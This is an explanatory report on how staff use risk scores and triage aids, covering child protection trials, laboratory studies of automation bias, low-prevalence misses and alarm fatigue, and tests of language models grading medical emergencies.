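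A trial would need about 2.5 million children, more than a third of all those reported in the country in a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 21% fall in deaths. It would need about 380,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 50% fall. Even if none of the roughly 2,600 Colorado children with a score had died, their true risk of death could still have been four times the national figure.

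The hospital index can also miss deaths, because it counts visits and would give the best possible result to a child who died at home without reaching a hospital. It is reasonable to expect fewer severe injuries to mean fewer deaths, but 29% of the children had no family history with the agency, and a score based on history will usually be low for a newborn whom nobody has reported before. If a low score made a team less vigilant about such a baby, the trial would almost certainly be too small to show it.

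### One officer at night

None of the child protection trials tested a decision made alone at night. In the main Colorado trial, the county's computers copied new reports into the state system after about 5 pm. The copying took 12 to 14 hours, and emergency calls and many evening calls never got a score. Douglas County's tool also lacked scores for some reports that came in after 5 pm. The teams met in the morning and spent about 20 minutes on each report.

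A police officer grading a missing person may have five minutes, a caller still on the line, and no colleague to consult. The Colorado benefit seems to have come from discussing hard cases, which an officer working alone can't do. Larger teams there narrowed the gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but Grimon and Mills couldn't tell whether they also prevented more harm, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random. The one judge in Wisconsin worked alone and barely responded to the score.

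If a score helps by saving people the work of reading a long file, a tired officer with no time to read it has the most to gain. But he is also the most likely to accept a low number without thinking, and if a low grade means that nobody goes out, the score could add missed cases. The Colorado workers were trained in what the score left out and had colleagues who could remind them of it.

A police force could run its own trial by showing officers the risk score on a randomly chosen half of night calls and keeping everything else the same. To measure missed cases, it would need hospital and coroners' records for everyone in both groups, including people whom officers graded low risk.

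## Laboratory studies of how people use warnings about rare harm

A field trial can show that a score helped without showing how people used it. In the laboratory, researchers know the right answer to every case in advance, so they can count the correct warnings people ignored and the false ones they followed. They can also choose how rare harm is, but nobody in the experiment is in danger.

### Missing what the aid missed

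Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. People then overlook problems that the aid did not flag, or act on a flag that other information contradicts.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It missed 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

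Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Telling staff that a tool is fallible is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent such errors.

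Overall, the students with the aid still did better, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. An agency that counted all errors equally would keep the aid. But if missing an event the aid did not flag were more than about three times as bad as any other error, the students would have done better without it.

Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%. Right suggestions may have improved accuracy, so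 the drop may overstate the harm done by wrong ones.

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* suggests that clinicians rely too heavily on a computer's marks mainly when they see them at the start, and less when they see them after making a first decision. That supports asking staff to record their own grade before they see a score, although the Douglas County teams, who formed a view first, mostly found reasons to dismiss the score.

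The Allegheny County screeners resisted faulty scores much better than Skitka's students resisted their aid, but they had learned the job without a score.

### Abandoning a tool after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier experiments, in which people chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Most people who had never seen the algorithm at work chose it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the person, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the person.

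The 2016 experiments tested whether people would be more willing to use a statistical model if they could change its forecasts. In the first, 288 people forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. They could use a model that was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

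A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how little control over a model's forecasts people needed to be willing to use it. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 points. People with some control also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

This suggests that a narrow override would keep staff using a score they might otherwise ignore or manipulate. But a one-step change on a risk scale may decide whether anybody goes out, so it can do more harm than a two-point change on a maths test. The nearest equivalent would let staff move a case a few places up or down a ranked list, which changes the response only for cases near the cut-off.

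Volunteers may also be more willing than professionals to use a formula. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that lay people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, while experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less and were less accurate as a result.

### When targets are scarce

People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiment on the effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did.

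The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A social worker who sees neglect every day could therefore be alert to harm in general but miss the signs of a rare, lethal kind.

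Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on professionals at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, so that about 1% of the cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

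Misses rose from the laboratory to the clinic, while false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, though the difference in false alarms could be chance. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a stricter threshold alone would have raised misses only to about 17%. Quicker searches, the different setting or chance must explain the rest of the increase.

Missing more cases when harm is rarer is not in itself a mistake, because if a miss stays equally bad relative to a false alarm, people should require stronger evidence as harm becomes rarer. The radiologists' error rates imply that they treated a miss as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm in the clinic, but less than twice as bad in the laboratory. Their threshold was higher in the clinic, but by far less than if they had kept the same ratio in both settings. The extra misses are a problem for a service that considers a miss worse than its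 staff's behaviour implies, as many would where the harm is a child's death.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were scarce, people became much more reluctant to report them, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change. Expertise made no significant difference. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average effect is probably too high.

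The effect was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues conclude that it may therefore be smaller in workplaces without such feedback than in the laboratory. Police work on missing people provides more of this feedback than most work does, because nearly everyone comes home within days, which seems to confirm the officer's low risk grade.

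### When nearly every warning is false

A second problem with low thresholds, often called alarm fatigue, is that people respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings that are usually false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested how the share of true warnings affects response times, which tend to lengthen after repeated false alarms.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, for example answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others answered nearly all or nearly none.

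Later results are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which people ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether or not the system was mostly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

The table below applies these findings to the agency in the worked example, which receives 10,000 reports, 100 of which will end in grave harm. The fourth column assumes that staff recognize 70% of the harmful cases among the flags, as the radiologists did in the clinic. The last column assumes that the share of flags they respond to equals the share that are true, as with Bliss's students, and that they can't tell which flags are true.

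| Reports flagged | Harmful cases among them | Share of flags that are true | Caught if staff recognize 70% | Caught if staff match their response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 | 4.8% | 17 | 1.2 |
| 1,030 | 37 | 3.6% | 26 | 1.3 |
| 3,040 | 67 | 2.2% | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7,570 | 95 | 1.3% | 67 | 1.2 |

Lowering the threshold raises the number of flags from 1,030 to 3,040, and the extra flags include 30 harmful cases. Staff would catch 21 of them under the first assumption and almost none under the second. The second is too pessimistic for staff who can read the file, and Bliss and colleagues tested no alarm that was true less than 25% of the time. In general, the lower threshold helps staff catch more harmful cases unless it cuts the share of flagged harmful cases they recognize by more than 45%.

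Staff also handle the cases the tool did not flag. If the tool flags a share S of the harmful cases, staff act on a share r of those, and they find a share u of the rest by themselves, the share caught is

Sr + (1 − S)u.

Lowering a tool's threshold makes it flag more of the harmful cases, but alarm fatigue makes staff act on fewer of its correct flags, and automation bias makes them catch fewer of the cases it misses. Suppose staff would catch 40% of harmful cases without a tool, and the tool flags 67%. If they act on only half of its correct flags and stop looking for the cases it misses, they catch about 34%, which is worse than having no tool.

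One solution is to make the first response automatic, such as a phone call to every family the tool flags, so that it doesn't depend on anyone believing the flag. This works only if the response is cheap and mild enough to use with thousands of harmless people.

### Language models as triage aids

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read a caller's free-text account, which an ordinary scoring formula can't. Researchers have tested such models on medical emergencies, where the urgency grade determines how soon a patient sees a doctor.

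Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race and what the family said, and collected 960 responses. Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately.

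Of the 33 errors behind that 52%, 28 involved an asthma attack and the other five involved a dangerous complication of diabetes. The tool made no such errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke.

When relatives or friends played down the symptoms, the share of borderline cases whose grade shifted rose from 3% to 13%. But only 21 of the 40 shifts in the experiment were towards less urgent care, so this reassurance seems to have destabilised the grades more than it lowered them.

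Normal test results had a more worrying effect. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the tool displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although blood tests cannot show whether he would take the pills. A missing person's family may likewise offer reassurance that has no bearing on the person's risk.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a different result for six other models on the original prompts. They graded 17% of the same emergencies too low, all in the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms. A clinician who checked the answers doubted that hospital was the only defensible advice for that version. When the question was in a patient's own words, the models did worse with free-text answers, so wording affects the results even when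 the facts stay the same.

Newer tests also give lower rates than the 52%. The first three rows below come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered breathing problems. The last two come from *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, which included the British health service's rule-based symptom checker.

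| System | Grave cases | Graded too low |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 50 | 11 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini, 2025 versions | 5 each | 0 |
| NHS 111 online symptom checker | 5 | 1 |

Five cases prove very little. A system that misses 45% of emergencies would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right.

### A threshold that nobody chose

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that much of ChatGPT Health's failure came from its threshold. They gave the same cases to GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the tool, and to GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of an emergency in one query and recommended a response in another. Comparing the two answers shows the cost ratio the model was in effect using.

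All four ranked the cases well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. When the prompt described a miss as five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, with no more false alarms. *CARE-Bench* (2026) also found that instructions reduced the share of cases that Mistral Large 3 graded too low from 33% to 10%, while the share it graded too high rose from 26% to 27%.

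An agency that uses a language model without stating a cost ratio therefore accepts one that nobody chose. Stating a ratio only partly solves the problem. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false alarm rate. The Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but by less than the prompt specified, and the smallest models hardly adjusted unless they could reason first. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues suggest setting the threshold using cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The models' high AUCs come from the same two illnesses, and fell to between 0.88 and 0.94 on a wider set.

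An agency cannot always rely on a model to report low confidence when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots graded 23 emergencies too low and stated high confidence every time. *ELICITED* (2026), which used hospital records, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they had graded a very urgent patient far too low, but that other models could make such errors without any drop in confidence. Passing uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch some of the worst errors made by GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but few of those made by the other models.

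Companies have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available. The miss rates may well be out of date, but someone still has to choose the threshold for a better model.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

These triage tests scored the models alone, and ChatGPT Health advises patients directly. The closest evidence on reviewers comes from experiments in which doctors make diagnoses with an AI's help.

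*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a laboratory study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and much of that gain disappeared when the suggestions were biased. People reviewing such advice catch some of its errors and adopt others.

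People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed more promise. By this standard, a pair can beat the person alone and still count as a loss. An average over all errors can also hide a change in missed cases.

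Human-AI combinations did better where people alone outperformed the AI. That was probably true of the Colorado child protection teams, who knew about the new allegation, which their score did not include. More recent diagnostic trials have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one that found a modest benefit from GPT-4 in patient care tasks, and others suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI. A reviewer therefore helps most when she has facts the tool lacks and time to use them.

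### Can volunteers and vignettes stand for professionals?

The direction of these effects carries over to professionals better than their size does. Radiologists show the low-prevalence effect, as do airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Experience weakens automation bias without removing it. But fear of blame could make officers less reluctant to report rare harm than students, who have nothing to lose from a miss.

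Vignettes are also easier than real calls. Every message in the psychiatric test had to contain all the facts needed for the right grade, while a frightened caller leaves things out. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore consider their test lenient.

Test sets also contain far too many emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases needed immediate hospital care. In the main set that Yamin and colleagues used, 11% did. If a model caught 95% of the emergencies in that main set and wrongly referred 12% of the other cases, about half of its referrals would be correct. If only 1% of cases were emergencies, about one in 14 referrals would be correct, and users would begin to learn that the model's warnings are usually false.

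An agency can measure how often its own staff miss dangerous cases by copying the method of Evans and colleagues. It could add old reports with known outcomes to the ordinary queue, with the names changed, and tell the worker that a report is a test only when she decides to act on it. With fifty reports of cases that ended in grave harm, the agency could measure a miss rate of 30% to within about 13 percentage points. It would need its staff's consent beforehand and would have to add the reports slowly enough that nobody came to expect them.
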